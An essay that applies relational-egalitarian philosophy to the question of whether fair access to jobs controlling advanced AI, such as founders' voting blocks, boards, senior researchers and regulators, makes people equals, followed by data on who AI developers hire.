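# Equal opportunity to hold positions of control over advanced AI

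## What is a position of control over advanced AI, and what would equal opportunity to hold one mean?

A position of control over advanced AI is a role whose holder can decide, or help decide, how the most capable AI systems are built, released, used or regulated. Many of these roles are at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others are in governments and in the outside organisations that test models. Few people hold these roles, but their decisions affect a very large number of others. One defence of this arrangement is that anyone may compete for the roles. The strength of this defence depends on which jobs give people control, what is wrong with unequal power, and what "equal opportunity" means, since philosophers use the phrase for several different standards.

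### Which roles carry control

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that one person has power over another when they can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires. He measures this power by its degree (how large and lasting the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they touch) and its concentration (how many people a single holder can reach). By these measures, at least six kinds of role matter for advanced AI.

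| Position | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|
| Controlling shareholder | Who fills some or all of the board's seats, and how other shareholder votes come out |
| Director or trustee | A director helps choose the chief executive and approve major plans; a trustee, at a company that has a trust of this kind, helps choose directors |
| Chief executive | What the company builds, when it releases a model and on what terms |
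| Senior researcher | What behaviour training rewards, and what a model must do or refuse to do |
| Regulator | Which rules developers must follow, and what happens to those that break them, within the limits of the law |
| Outside evaluator | What to test a model for and what to report about it, though usually not whether the company releases it |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also one of seven people who together hold most of the company's voting power. Anthropic had gone public by 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Members of the public get one vote per share, but the seven hold 50.1% of the voting power through a company that owns a single special share, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays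 TechCrunch, adds that the seven, who are the company's founders, need a majority among themselves to cast that vote as a block, so four people can be enough to decide it.

Even so, 50.1% of the votes does not give the founders' block control of the board, because it can elect only three of the seven directors. The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold a class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees also give non-binding advice to the board and the company's leaders. Under the charter in force shortly before the company went public, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which cites the company's certificate of incorporation. A tie was possible because one seat was vacant, leaving six directors to vote.

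Further down the company, control is more technical. Lazar points out that engineers who build a recommendation system must choose its goal and then a measurable proxy for that goal. Both choices shape what millions of people see. The people who write a language model's rules of behaviour are in a similar position. When a model refuses a request that breaks the company's terms, it enforces a rule that applies to every user, usually with no appeal. Lazar counts this as governing users as well as making the model safe. A researcher with a real say over such a rule holds a position of control, regardless of job title.

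Most jobs at a developer do not pass that test. A recruiter, a salesperson, a data-centre technician or an engineer who speeds up someone else's training run may be highly paid and hard to replace but have no say over what the company trains, what the model may do or when it goes on sale. Ordinary staff can have a small role in rare circumstances. At Anthropic, 凤凰网 reports, a board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote. Figures on who gets hired by AI developers therefore provide some information about the route to control but rather little about control itself.

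### What is wrong with unequal power

Powerful people may use their power badly, but relational equality gives a separate reason to object to their power. It is the ideal that people stand to one another as equals, with no one socially above or below another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) contrasts it with distributive equality, which concerns whether people have equal shares of some good, such as money or welfare. A society could divide its income evenly and still lack relational equality if some of its members had to obey the rest. Lazar applies the point to AI, arguing that if one person has power over another who has none in return, their relationship is unequal whether the first treats the second well or badly.

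*Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (Anderson, 2024) distinguishes social hierarchy, a durable inequality between groups that laws, norms and habits sustain, from the ranks of office inside a firm, school or agency. Anderson accepts that large organisations need offices with different powers, but warns that these ranks are often oppressive too. Chief executives' authority over staff comes from a rank of office. But their decisions about an AI model also affect people outside the company, so the usual case for ranks inside an organisation does not obviously justify their power over outsiders.

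Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, has developed a detailed account of when unequal power is objectionable. In *The Pecking Order*, a short summary of his 2023 book of that name, Kolodny (2024) holds that people have an objection to being set beneath another person that unfair shares of goods and violations of rights cannot explain. The inequality may be one of power, authority or what he calls regard, meaning favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) distinguishes two forms of it: someone may have power over me, or may have more power than I do over third parties without being able to do anything to me in particular. The head of an AI developer could stand above an ordinary citizen in both ways.

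Nobody objects to every inequality of this sort, and Kolodny explains why with tempering factors, which are features of unequal power that make it "count less, or not at all, as objectionable relations of inferiority" (quoted in *The Pecking Order*, Wilson's 2024 review of the book). For example, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can override the learner, but this power is tempered because it lasts only an hour, covers only driving, and ends if the learner changes schools. Another tempering factor is that the two people meet as equals elsewhere, as an employer and an employee do when each has one vote in an election.

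Some gaps will not shrink in this way. Nobody can leave the state without giving something up, and its powers cover most of life. Kolodny has a second set of factors for such cases, and Sharp (2023) picks out three of them in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*. First, impersonal reasons must justify the power, so that it does not exist for the holder's own benefit. Second, officials must have no more discretion than those reasons require. Third, the people under the power must have an equal opportunity to influence its use. Kolodny devised these factors for governments, but Wilson suggests they may also apply to firms.

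AI developers fall between the driving school and the state. A user can close a chatbot account, but it is much harder to avoid a model that an employer, a bank or a benefits office has adopted. Lazar argues that automation tends to increase the degree, scope and concentration of power together. The more this happens, the less an easy exit can temper that power, and the more the second set of factors matters. An equal chance to hold the power is not among the three factors Sharp picks out, and philosophers dispute whether it tempers power at all.

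### Four standards

Formal equality of opportunity, the least demanding standard here, lets anyone apply and gives the job to the best-qualified applicant. Elford, in *Equality of Opportunity*, shows that this combines two ideas. One is that no law, threat or prejudice shuts anyone out. The other, which he calls meritocratic, is that qualifications for the role decide who gets it. A hiring process can satisfy one without the other. The meritocratic idea also has different versions. If a company never advertises a post and headhunts the best person in the world for it, it satisfies one version, since nothing stopped others from becoming the best and getting the call. It fails another version, which values open competition even if that sometimes picks a slightly weaker candidate.

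Fair equality of opportunity is John Rawls's more demanding standard. It keeps the open competition and adds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the "same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". Elford retells a story from the philosopher Bernard Williams that shows why the addition matters. A society gives great prestige to its warriors, who used to come only from rich families. A reform opens the competition to everyone and selects on physical strength. The new warriors still all come from rich families, because everyone else is too badly fed to be strong. The poor have no realistic chance, even though no rule excludes them. Elford adds that even if the state fed everyone and taught sword skills in every school, rich parents could still buy private tuition and restore the advantage.

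Rawls's standard has its own difficulty because class affects how far people develop their talents and how hard they try. If "talent" means ability at the time of the interview, much of the unfairness has already happened. Native ability is hard to measure, and an untrained person who has a lot of it is still not the best-qualified applicant. For technical posts, the most workable reading is probably to ask whether people who could have become equally good had equal access to the training.

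Both standards allow success to depend on talent. Under equal chance, however, everyone has the same probability of selection, whatever their abilities. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, observes that people who speak of an equal opportunity to hold office may mean either this or Rawls's standard, and that the two lead to very different institutions. If they mean equal prospects for everyone equally keen to serve, elections fail badly, because voters respond to charisma, looks and skill at speaking. A lottery might do better. If they mean equal prospects only among people with similar talent and motivation, well-designed examinations could meet the standard.

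Equal influence, by contrast, requires that everyone subject to a power have the same opportunity to affect how it is used, whoever holds the position. Even a person who will never run for office can have it. Kolodny's account of democracy, as Wilson sets it out, suggests what this would take in practice. The people as a body must be able to determine who holds office, constrain or overrule what officeholders do, and give them directions that they follow. Each citizen must also have an equal opportunity to influence that body. A company could hire with perfect fairness without giving the people its models affect any of these powers or opportunities.

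### One seat and 1,000 adults

A simple example shows how the standards differ. Suppose one person holds the only position of control and makes decisions that govern 1,000 adults, 200 from rich homes and 800 from other homes. Two per cent of each group has the talent the job needs, which makes 4 people from rich homes and 16 from other homes. All 20 are equally willing to do the job. The job also requires training, which all 4 talented people from rich homes receive but only 4 of the other 16 receive.

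If the seat is instead open to everyone and the 8 trained people are equally likely to win it, a talented person from a rich home has a 1 in 8 chance. Only 4 of the 16 talented people from other homes get trained, so each of the 16 has a chance of 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 32. Formal equality holds, since anyone could apply and the winner is as well qualified as any other applicant. Fair equality fails, because talented people from rich homes are four times as likely to win as talented people from other homes. If all 20 talented people get training, each has a 1 in 20 chance and both standards hold. If all 1,000 people draw lots, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

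| How the seat is filled | Talented, from a rich home | Talented, from another home | Without the talent | People under the holder's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among the 8 trained people | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 | 0 | 999 |
| Choice among all 20 talented people, once trained | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 0 | 999 |
| Lot among all 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |

The change from the first row to the second matters a good deal for relations between groups. In the first row, people from rich homes are a fifth of the population but win the seat half the time. If that continued over generations, it would begin to look like social hierarchy in Anderson's sense, with one group durably on top. In the second row, they win one time in five, which matches their share of the population.

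The lot produces the same one in five. Parents who did not yet know whether their newborn had the talent would see no difference between the second row and the third, because the child's chance is 1 in 1,000 (2% of 1 in 20) in both, from either kind of home. The two differ once people know their abilities. Fair competition leaves 980 of the 1,000 with no chance, while the lot gives them the same chance as everyone else but, 98 times in 100, selects someone without the talent for the job.

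In every row of the table, the last column shows one person holding power over 999, whether that person had rich parents, won a fair contest or drew the right ticket. To change this, the 1,000 would need something that none of the three methods provides, such as a regular vote, with one vote each, on instructions that the holder must follow. Adding such a vote to any row would not change anyone's chance of getting the seat.

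The example separates the question of who gets the seat from the question of what its holder may do to everyone else. Standards of opportunity apply only to the first. Elford makes the same point about jobs in general, that a rule for choosing the best-qualified person does not settle which positions should exist or what should come with them. The same fair contest, with the same 1 in 20 odds, could fill a seat whose holder picks the colour of the town's buses or one whose holder can cut off anyone's electricity.

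## Does a fair chance to hold power make people the equals of those who hold it?

Suppose a resident objects that one person in her town can cut off her electricity, and her neighbours reply that she could have applied for that person's job. The reply has some force, because if it is true, her family, sex and race are not why she is under that person's power, and she had the same right as everyone else to compete for the job when it was vacant. Philosophers disagree about what else the reply establishes, including whether it makes her that person's equal in the relational sense.

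### The case for fair access

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and attach to offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. He requires open positions less for the sake of efficiency than because people whom the rules shut out of a post would have a just complaint, even if they were better off as a result. They would lose the fulfilment that comes from doing responsible work well. He applies the same standard to government. In a passage that Ingham quotes, he writes that people "similarly endowed and motivated should have roughly the same chance" of reaching positions of political authority.

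Elizabeth Anderson's "anticaste principle", quoted in Daniel Viehoff's *Power and Equality* (2019), forbids giving anyone a lower post because of an identity or status that society assigned to them at birth. A society that follows this principle can still have bosses and subordinates, which fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of equal opportunity as an ideal opposed to caste but not to hierarchy as such. But if birth does not determine who is subordinate, the people in charge will find it harder to become a lasting group. This matters because Anderson defines social hierarchy as a durable inequality between groups. In her 2024 lecture, she adds that unequal esteem for individual achievement rarely becomes such a hierarchy in a society that insists on equal political power, but an equal chance to gain power falls well short of equal power.

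In *Equality and Hierarchy*, Jonathan Wolff sets out what he calls the liberal theory of hierarchy, which he later questions. The theory separates esteem from status. People may admire a good singer or a clever colleague, but the admiration should have no further consequences. Posts that carry extra power or pay need a stronger defence. Society must have a real need for such posts, and everyone must have had a genuine opportunity to get one, which requires both fair selection and an upbringing that let people develop the relevant talents. Wolff thinks the theory also implicitly requires the holder to do the job well.

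For example, surgeons direct other people during operations because someone has to. If medical schools admit fairly, children from poor districts can realistically qualify, and the surgeons are competent, a nurse who takes their orders has little reason to think that society ranks her as a lesser person.

Wolff doubts that people's respect for someone's skill stays confined to that person's work. He uses an example from the philosopher David Miller about two doctors, John and Peter. John is the better doctor, so a patient is right to prefer him, but nobody has reason to defer to him on anything else. In practice, Wolff suspects, people who know how good John is may give more weight to his political opinions or offer him a better seat at a public event. He calls this overspill. Fair competition for medical jobs doesn't prevent this and might even encourage it, since everyone knows that John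 earned his place.

Viehoff argues more directly that people can have equal status even when some have more power than others. He compares two societies. In one, doctors on duty may park where others may not, and other drivers must get out of the way when a doctor turns on a flashing light. In the other, lords have the same parking rights, and commoners must move aside when they see a lord's insignia on a carriage. The privileges are almost identical, yet only the lords seem to rank above everyone else. Viehoff thinks this is because the societies justify the privileges differently. Doctors get theirs because everyone, counted equally, is better off if doctors reach their patients quickly, while lords get theirs because society regards them as more important.

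On this account, people with unequal power can still have equal status, but only if their society can justify the inequality without assuming that some people matter more than others. The standard for friendship is stricter. If one friend insists on choosing where the two go on holiday because she is paying or has better taste, the friendship suffers, even if her taste really is better. But a political community consists mostly of strangers, and Viehoff doubts that the standards of friendship apply to it.

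Fair access could be evidence of what a privilege is for. It is easier to believe that a doctor's flashing light exists for patients if anyone may train as a doctor, whereas if only doctors' children may, the light begins to look like the lord's insignia. But fair access cannot be sufficient, because a society could hold a fair contest for the right to ride in the lord's carriage.

### Where Kolodny puts equal opportunity

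If a chance at office makes unequal power less objectionable, it would probably be among Kolodny's tempering factors, which he divides into primary and secondary. Primary factors keep the inequality small, as the short lesson and easy exit do for the driving instructor's power. In *Relations of Inferiority*, Elena Icardi gives the example of a student, who can stand below a teacher without having any complaint.

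Secondary factors apply to power that nobody can reduce in these ways, such as the state's. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) lists five such factors that concern officials. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to a tax office.

| Secondary factor | In a tax office |
|---|---|
| Impersonal reasons justify the power | Taxes pay for things the public needs, and the power does not exist for the inspectors' benefit |
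| Officials use the power only for those reasons | An inspector may not open a file out of curiosity or spite |
| Officials' decisions apply to officials too | Inspectors pay tax under the same rules as everyone else |
| Citizens have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use the power | Every adult has one vote on who writes the tax law |
| Officials answer to citizens, who do not answer to officials in the same way | Taxpayers can get an inspector disciplined, but an inspector cannot punish taxpayers for complaining |

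The list of factors does not include a chance to become a tax inspector. Sharp and Wilson also go through the factors in their reviews of Kolodny's book, and neither mentions such a chance.

Kolodny gives equality of opportunity two other roles. First, according to Wilson, he counts an opportunity to occupy an office, like safety and material goods, among the things that can improve a person's situation, so someone may have a claim to it simply as a benefit. Second, he includes equality of opportunity among the familiar political ideas that, as Sharp explains, nobody can fully account for without accepting that people have a claim against being set beneath others. On this view, a closed profession is wrong partly because it places some people below others. That is a good reason to open the profession, but it does not follow that opening it makes its members and everyone else equals, because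 other things may still place some people below others.

For Kolodny, a chain of control makes citizens the equals of officials. In a block of 100 flats, for example, the caretaker might be able to lock residents out of the laundry. If a board can overrule and dismiss the caretaker, residents live under the board's power more than the caretaker's. If the residents control the board, with one vote each, no resident has more say than another. Sharp describes the general rule as equality at a higher level of decision-making tempering inequality at a lower one. Neither step depends on whether any of the residents could have become caretaker.

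### Ingham's dilemma

Ingham rejects the view that unequal political power is compatible with social equality as long as everyone had an equal opportunity to acquire that power. He says that anyone who justifies representative democracy by appeal to social equality must be able to explain why it is better than the alternatives, including rule by an unelected elite. He then examines whether either of the two main meanings of "equal opportunity" can provide that explanation.

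Rawls's standard of equal opportunity requires that people with the same talent and motivation have the same prospects. Elections might meet this standard in ideal conditions. Ingham imagines an idealised version of a system that the political theorist Daniel Bell has defended, in which the officials who propose and vote on laws rise through examinations and promotion. With good enough examinations, two people with the same talent and motivation would have about the same chance of reaching office, so this system would meet the standard as well as elections do. Yet its citizens have no vote on who governs them. If Rawls's standard were all that social equality required, there would be no egalitarian reason to prefer democracy to this system.

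If equal opportunity instead means an equal chance for everyone with the same motivation, the examination system fails, because less able candidates have worse prospects. Elected government fails too, because voters would still prefer eloquent and attractive candidates even in a society without poverty or prejudice. Since both systems fail this standard, it gives no more reason to prefer democracy than a standard they both pass.

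A defender of fair access could accept one of these results. She might say that citizens of an ideal examination state really would be the equals of their rulers. Or she might give up elections in favour of lotteries, which Ingham notes some political theorists already regard as more democratic. Either reply keeps the link between fair access and equality, but requires her to deny that elections do anything special for equality. The dilemma therefore does not refute her outright, though it does prevent her from using fair access to explain why an elected president seems less of a superior than an unelected one.

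Ingham thinks Viehoff's test is also too easy to pass. The philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed giving the vote only to people who pass a competence test, and Bell wants examinations for high office. Both argue without assuming that some people's interests matter more than others'. A society that believed either argument could sincerely tell people without votes that their interests counted equally, but it would still seem odd to call them the political equals of voters.

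### Fair contests for unacceptable power

An example of Anderson's, which Ingham quotes, makes the dilemma's results much harder to accept. She imagines a fair lottery in which everyone has the same chance of becoming a plantation overseer, and the losers do gang labour under the overseers' "comprehensive and arbitrary rule". The labourers are plainly not the overseers' equals, even though nobody could complain about the draw.

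| How people get the power | Equal prospects for equal talent and motivation | Equal prospects for everyone equally motivated | Those under the power have a say in its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal examinations | Yes | No | No |
| Ideal elections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lottery for overseer | Yes | Yes | No |

The plantation does better than an ideal democracy by the two standards of opportunity, so a theory of social equality needs more than those two.

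Taking turns in power is better than a single draw that fixes everyone's place for life, but when posts are few it still leaves most people under arbitrary orders at any given time. Aristotle thought that citizens could be equals by ruling and being ruled in turn. Suppose the plantation has 100 people and 5 overseers, and draws new lots every January for 40 years. On average, each person spends 2 years as an overseer and 38 in the gang, though about 13 in every 100 never become one. Strict turns would give everyone exactly 2 years as an overseer. Sharp points out that rotation also shortens the time anyone spends under a particular person's power. Under either system, though, 95 people work under arbitrary orders each year. Taking turns helps even less when there are fewer posts. If 1,000 adults share one seat and the holder changes every year, a full round takes 1,000 years.

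Bernard Williams's example of a warrior society is usually used to show that an open contest can be unfair, because the children of the well fed keep winning it. In the version retold in *What Is Equal Opportunity* (2014), a blog post, the number of places is fixed, and the warriors get all the prestige and good things that the society has to offer. Suppose reformers give every child the same food, training and encouragement, so that parentage no longer predicts who wins. If 10,000 teenagers compete for 100 places, 9,900 still end up with none of the good things. The reform changes which teenagers miss out, and their families can no longer say that the warriors' children had a head start, but the gap between warriors and everyone else is as wide as before.

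The political theorist John Schaar made a broader complaint of this kind in his 1967 essay *Equality of Opportunity, and Beyond*. He thought the ideal was conservative because it gives everyone the same right to compete at whatever their society already prizes, but no say over what that is. A warrior society could make its contest perfectly fair and still prize skill at war above other abilities. Schaar also feared that fairer competition could set people further apart, because the winners would see their rank as their own achievement and the losers would have nobody else to blame. These objections count against expecting a fair contest to make people equal in rank, but they don't justify closing the contest, which would deny the people outside it even the chance to win.

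Competitors can have some control over where they end up and still not be equals. Viehoff mentions peonage, in which debtors in effect sell themselves into temporary slavery. A society can treat peons as a lower caste while the debt lasts, even though they made the bargain themselves. If agreeing to a low rank doesn't make someone an equal, losing a fair contest for a high one hardly will.

### Complaints about selection and complaints about power

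Someone under another person's power can object to how that person was selected ("Why them and not me?") or to the power itself ("Why should anyone have this power over me?"). When the resident's neighbours told her that she could have applied, they answered the first objection. If she was making the second, they didn't address it.

T. M. Scanlon, in *Equality of Opportunity: A Normative Anatomy*, gives the distinction a more exact form. When someone objects to having less than others, he thinks, a full answer must establish three things:

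1. There is a good justification for having an institution that produces inequalities of this kind.
2. The process that gave the advantage to others was fair.
3. Nobody wronged the person who lost out by leaving them without the qualifications they needed.

Equality of opportunity covers the second and third points. It is "not a justification for inequality but an independent requirement", so an inequality must meet it and also have a separate justification.

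Scanlon also argues that the purpose of a post determines what counts as merit. If rural areas are short of doctors, a medical school may reasonably prefer applicants who will work there. If a group needs someone to coordinate its work and the job takes no special skill, nobody merits it more than anyone else, and he suggests that fairness might require drawing lots. A selection committee therefore cannot defend its choice as fair without explaining what good the post does. There is no acceptable explanation for the post of plantation overseer, so even if some candidates are better than others at forcing enslaved people to work, that is no reason to give any of them the job.

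A post can be well worth having and still be filled unfairly. Scanlon describes a case in which many candidates are equally qualified and all the winners are friends of people in power. The institution loses nothing, because the winners will do the work as well as anyone, yet the choice still seems objectionable. Scanlon is unsure how to explain this, but suggests that people may have a separate claim to fair treatment. Whatever the explanation, people can still have a complaint about how an officeholder was selected, even if that person is excellent and has properly limited powers.

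Viehoff defines political power as an opportunity to influence political decisions, and distinguishes this from an opportunity to acquire such an opportunity. In his example, people can vote in June only if they registered in May. In May they have an opportunity to acquire power over the June decision, but those who don't register have no power over it in June. Viehoff leaves open whether they have any right to complain, given that they could have registered.

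Like voter registration, a competition for office offers people a chance to acquire influence later, but the chance is worse. All 1,000 adults in a town can get a vote by registering. If all 1,000 compete for a single seat, 999 will fail however hard they try. A person who forgot to register may have only herself to blame for lacking influence, but that cannot be true of 999 people who did everything the contest required.

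Defenders of fair access might compare power to other scarce goods. When two patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems to respect them equally, even though only one will get it, and they might argue that a fair contest for power does the same. I think most relational egalitarians would reply that the kidney gives the winner no authority over the loser, and the two patients need have nothing more to do with each other. After a contest for power, the losers must live under the winner's decisions, and relational equality concerns that later relationship.

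### Would equal influence do better?

Kolodny's alternative to a chance at office is an equal opportunity to influence the people who hold it. Sharp objects that he seems to put too much weight on this. A bondsman who chooses the next master jointly with a million others is still in servitude, and the subjects of an elected absolute monarch are not the monarch's equals. In a similar example from Ingham, a dead owner's will lets a slave pick a new owner from a list. Having a say in who rules them does these people little good, just as a fair chance to become the overseer did little good for Anderson's labourers.

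Sharp then softens his own criticism because he thinks it oversimplifies Kolodny. He reads Kolodny as saying that equal influence works only if it continues over time, through regular elections, and the people actually control their officials. Equal influence also requires the other secondary factors, so that impersonal reasons justify each office and limit what its holder may decide. An elected absolute monarch does not meet these conditions.

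This makes Kolodny's position more plausible but its requirements harder to meet. Sharp doubts that the people clearly rank above their representatives in any realistic democracy, and thinks it more accurate to say that each has power over the other. He would rely more on other remedies, including rotation, selection by lot, referendums, dividing powers among more offices, and making it easier for people to leave.

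In his 2024 article *What Is the Point of Political Equality*, Daniel Wodak argues that equal opportunity for influence "should not be an orthodoxy" about political equality, any more than equal opportunity for well-being is an orthodoxy about material equality. He does accept that political equality needs explaining separately from material equality, and cites Harry Brighouse's example of a beneficent dictatorship to show why someone might think so.

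Some egalitarians care about how well off people actually are, and do not think it is enough for everyone to have had the same chance to do well. A similar objection could apply to replacing equal opportunity for office with equal opportunity for influence. In a town where all adults have the same opportunity to attend meetings, lobby officials and organise votes, one family might do all of it while everyone else stays at home. That family would have more influence despite the equal opportunity, and whether the others have a complaint may depend on why they stay at home. Even so, equal opportunity for influence has the advantage that everyone in town can use it at once, unlike a chance at office.

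Pettit objects to Kolodny on different grounds. He is a republican, meaning that he understands freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere more or less at will in the other's important choices, whether or not they ever do. A boss who could fire an employee for speaking out at election time dominates her, even if the boss is happy for her to speak.

Kolodny prefers to object to subordination, but Pettit thinks this makes the problem too easy to solve. As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power makes someone a superior only if they use or welcome it, or if the weaker person submits to it. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. On this view, Nora would no longer be subordinate if Torvald meant entirely well and regretted the power the law gave him over her. The law would still let him control her life if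 he changed his mind.

Pettit sees the same weakness in the secondary tempering factors. These could be limits that a constitution imposes on officials or standards that decent officials apply to themselves. He finds Kolodny unclear about which he means, and thinks self-restraint would probably be enough on Kolodny's account. It would not be enough for a republican, because officials who restrain themselves can stop doing so.

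He also finds Kolodny's formal test of equal influence easy to pass. Two people pass it if their votes would have the same chance of deciding the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Suppose three people decide by majority. For each person, the other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so each has a one-half chance of deciding the outcome. Now suppose two of them always vote together. The third never decides anything, but her chance under the test is still one half, because the test doesn't take into account how people actually vote. Kolodny acknowledges this and, as Sharp explains, requires further conditions outside the formal rules, including limits on inequality of wealth, since rich people can turn money into influence.

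In 2025, Kolodny had already replied to other republicans that their idea of domination confuses protection from interference with social rank, and that unequal rank can exist where nobody interferes. His example is a society in which private drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, stop only for white people. Drivers who pass a black hitchhiker do not interfere with anyone's choice, yet white people clearly have higher status.

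Both sides seem to be right about their own cases. A rule that closes an office to some group resembles the drivers' refusal, since it insults even people who never wanted the job, and fair access removes that insult. But fair access doesn't reduce the power that worries Pettit. He says that lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim would dominate everyone at the beach. Even if the council chose the lifeguards through a fair swimming trial, swimmers would be just as much at their mercy. A short list of permitted grounds for refusal, with an independent person to hear appeals, would help much more.

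Ingham resolves his dilemma along these lines. He thinks that equals can differ in power so long as nobody has greater *arbitrary* power, meaning power to settle political decisions according to personal preference. Elected representatives inevitably have more power than voters, but they need not have more arbitrary power. The unelected officials of an examination state do have more arbitrary power, even if they passed fair examinations and mean well. This also explains why the overseer lottery fails so badly, which neither standard of opportunity could explain.

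### The version that survives

People can object to an office because it is closed to them or because it is too powerful, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Only one family may supply a constitutional monarch, and citizens can reasonably object to this even though the monarch cannot do much to them. Wolff uses the British public's attitude to the Royal Family as an example of hierarchical feeling where there is little or no actual relationship. Opening the throne to all applicants would deal with the objection to the monarch. If open competition were used to choose an absolute ruler, citizens could still object to the ruler's unchecked powers, and dealing with that objection would require taking those powers away.

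A fair chance at power therefore does not by itself make people the equals of those who hold it. A weaker claim is much more defensible: people cannot fully be the equals of officeholders if birth or favouritism kept them out of office, and fair access removes that obstacle. Whether they are equals also depends on whether there are good impersonal reasons for the power, whether the holder's discretion stays within the limits those reasons set, and whether the people affected can enforce those limits.

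In *What Could Justify Representative Democracy*, Landa and Pevnick (2018) also treat fair access as a reason for choosing among institutions that are justified on other grounds. They argue that egalitarian considerations do not justify representative democracy by themselves, but do give reason to prefer the forms of it that respect equal votes and equal opportunity for access to office.

Some egalitarians would still regret something about even the best arrangement. Viehoff distinguishes between treating equal power as a starting point and as an ideal. If it is only a starting point, a good enough reason for unequal power cancels the case for equality, and nothing of value is lost. If it is an ideal, that reason may outweigh the case for equality, but something of value is still lost. Fair access to power does not settle which view is right.

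How much fair access matters also varies by post. The doctor's flashing light is a narrow privilege with an obvious reason, so the fairness of medical admissions may be almost the only thing left to argue about. If someone can decide, on personal judgment alone, what an AI model will refuse to do for millions of users, there is much to argue about in the power itself before considering whether the hiring process was fair.

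## Who gets the technical jobs at AI developers?

Of the six kinds of role that carry control over advanced AI, senior researcher is the one an outsider can most plausibly reach by applying for a job. Companies advertise technical posts and test the people who apply, whereas a founder's block of votes is not open to applicants. If equal opportunity exists for any of these roles, it should exist for this one.

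Most of the available counts of developers' staff come from firms that collect online profiles, chiefly from LinkedIn. These counts miss people who have no profile or never update it, and rely on the job titles people give themselves. They also cover only people who were hired, and without the number of applicants, nobody can calculate an applicant's chance of success. None of the counts records parents' occupations or earnings, which a direct test of fair equality of opportunity would need.

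### How many openings lead to control

Job advertisements give some idea of how few posts at a frontier developer carry control. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson categorized the roles leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with 31% of Anthropic's openings (up from 17% a year earlier) and 28% of OpenAI's (up from 18%). Research accounted for 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

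OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3% of its list, so it had about 700 openings in total, including roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales.

Some of the sales openings are technical jobs. Roles that help customers adopt AI made up 11% of Anthropic's openings and 17% of OpenAI's. An engineer who sets up a chatbot for a bank may need to be an excellent programmer but has no say over the model itself.

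Job postings are a rough guide, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none, and openings describe the staff a company wants rather than its current staff. Not every research job carries control either, since a junior researcher may spend years running experiments that someone else chose. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, promises engineers "as much input into Anthropic's direction as anyone else". However, employees other than the founders get a special class of share that lets them vote only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

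### Universities and doctorates

The most detailed figures on where staff studied are for OpenAI. In December 2024, Mortensen (2024) reported that Stanford was the most common university, with 13.0% of staff, followed by Berkeley with 11.3%, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 7.2% and Carnegie Mellon with 6.0%. Together, the four account for 37.5%, or somewhat less if some people attended more than one.

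These percentages may be misleading. They imply a total of about 1,480 people, while the job-function figures in the same breakdown imply about 3,500, probably because more than half of the profiles named no university. Graduates of famous universities may be more eager to name theirs. The figures also include marketing and administrative staff, not just the people who build models.

Later counts largely agree on the order. A ranking from workforce.ai, a firm that tracks professional profiles, puts the same four universities at the top, with Stanford well ahead, according to Briefly's *New ranking*, a summary of a Business Insider article. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) reports data from another firm, Harmonic, in which the top ten universities are all American, whereas Mortensen ranked Oxford tenth.

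Anthropic looks similar, though the sample is much smaller. The unsigned *Anthropic talent report* covers 61 of the company's research engineers and finds that 45.9% have doctorates. Berkeley, Stanford and MIT are prominent among the universities they attended. Anthropic likewise says that about half of its technical staff have doctorates. It adds that about half had no previous experience in machine learning, and that plenty of its staff never went to college.

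*Anthropic's Talent Profile*, by SuanNi, relays a larger analysis with a different result. The talent lead of a company called Fonzi AI analyzed the résumés of 1,680 Anthropic engineers. Most had at least 12 years' experience, often at Google, Meta or a similar firm, and had built large computing systems. The talent lead concluded that Anthropic prefers such people to holders of doctorates. The results may differ partly because of job titles, since people who keep thousands of chips running and people who design training methods can both call themselves engineers.

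The main evidence that elite credentials matter less than they did comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Its *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools* (2024) used the firm's own database of online profiles to track hiring at leading AI companies, and found that the share of hires with a degree from a top university or a doctorate had fallen significantly since 2015. A TechCrunch article, *There's an AI brain drain in academia*, puts the share at around 35% in 2015 and close to 18% in 2023.

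The fall is probably real. SignalFire says it happened partly because companies wanted more people than the top universities could supply. But the number of hires with elite credentials can grow even as their share falls. If a company hired 100 people in 2015, 35 of them with elite credentials, and 1,000 in 2023, 180 of them with elite credentials, the share would have roughly halved while the number grew about fivefold. If the first 35 now run the research teams, the people in charge are no more varied than before.

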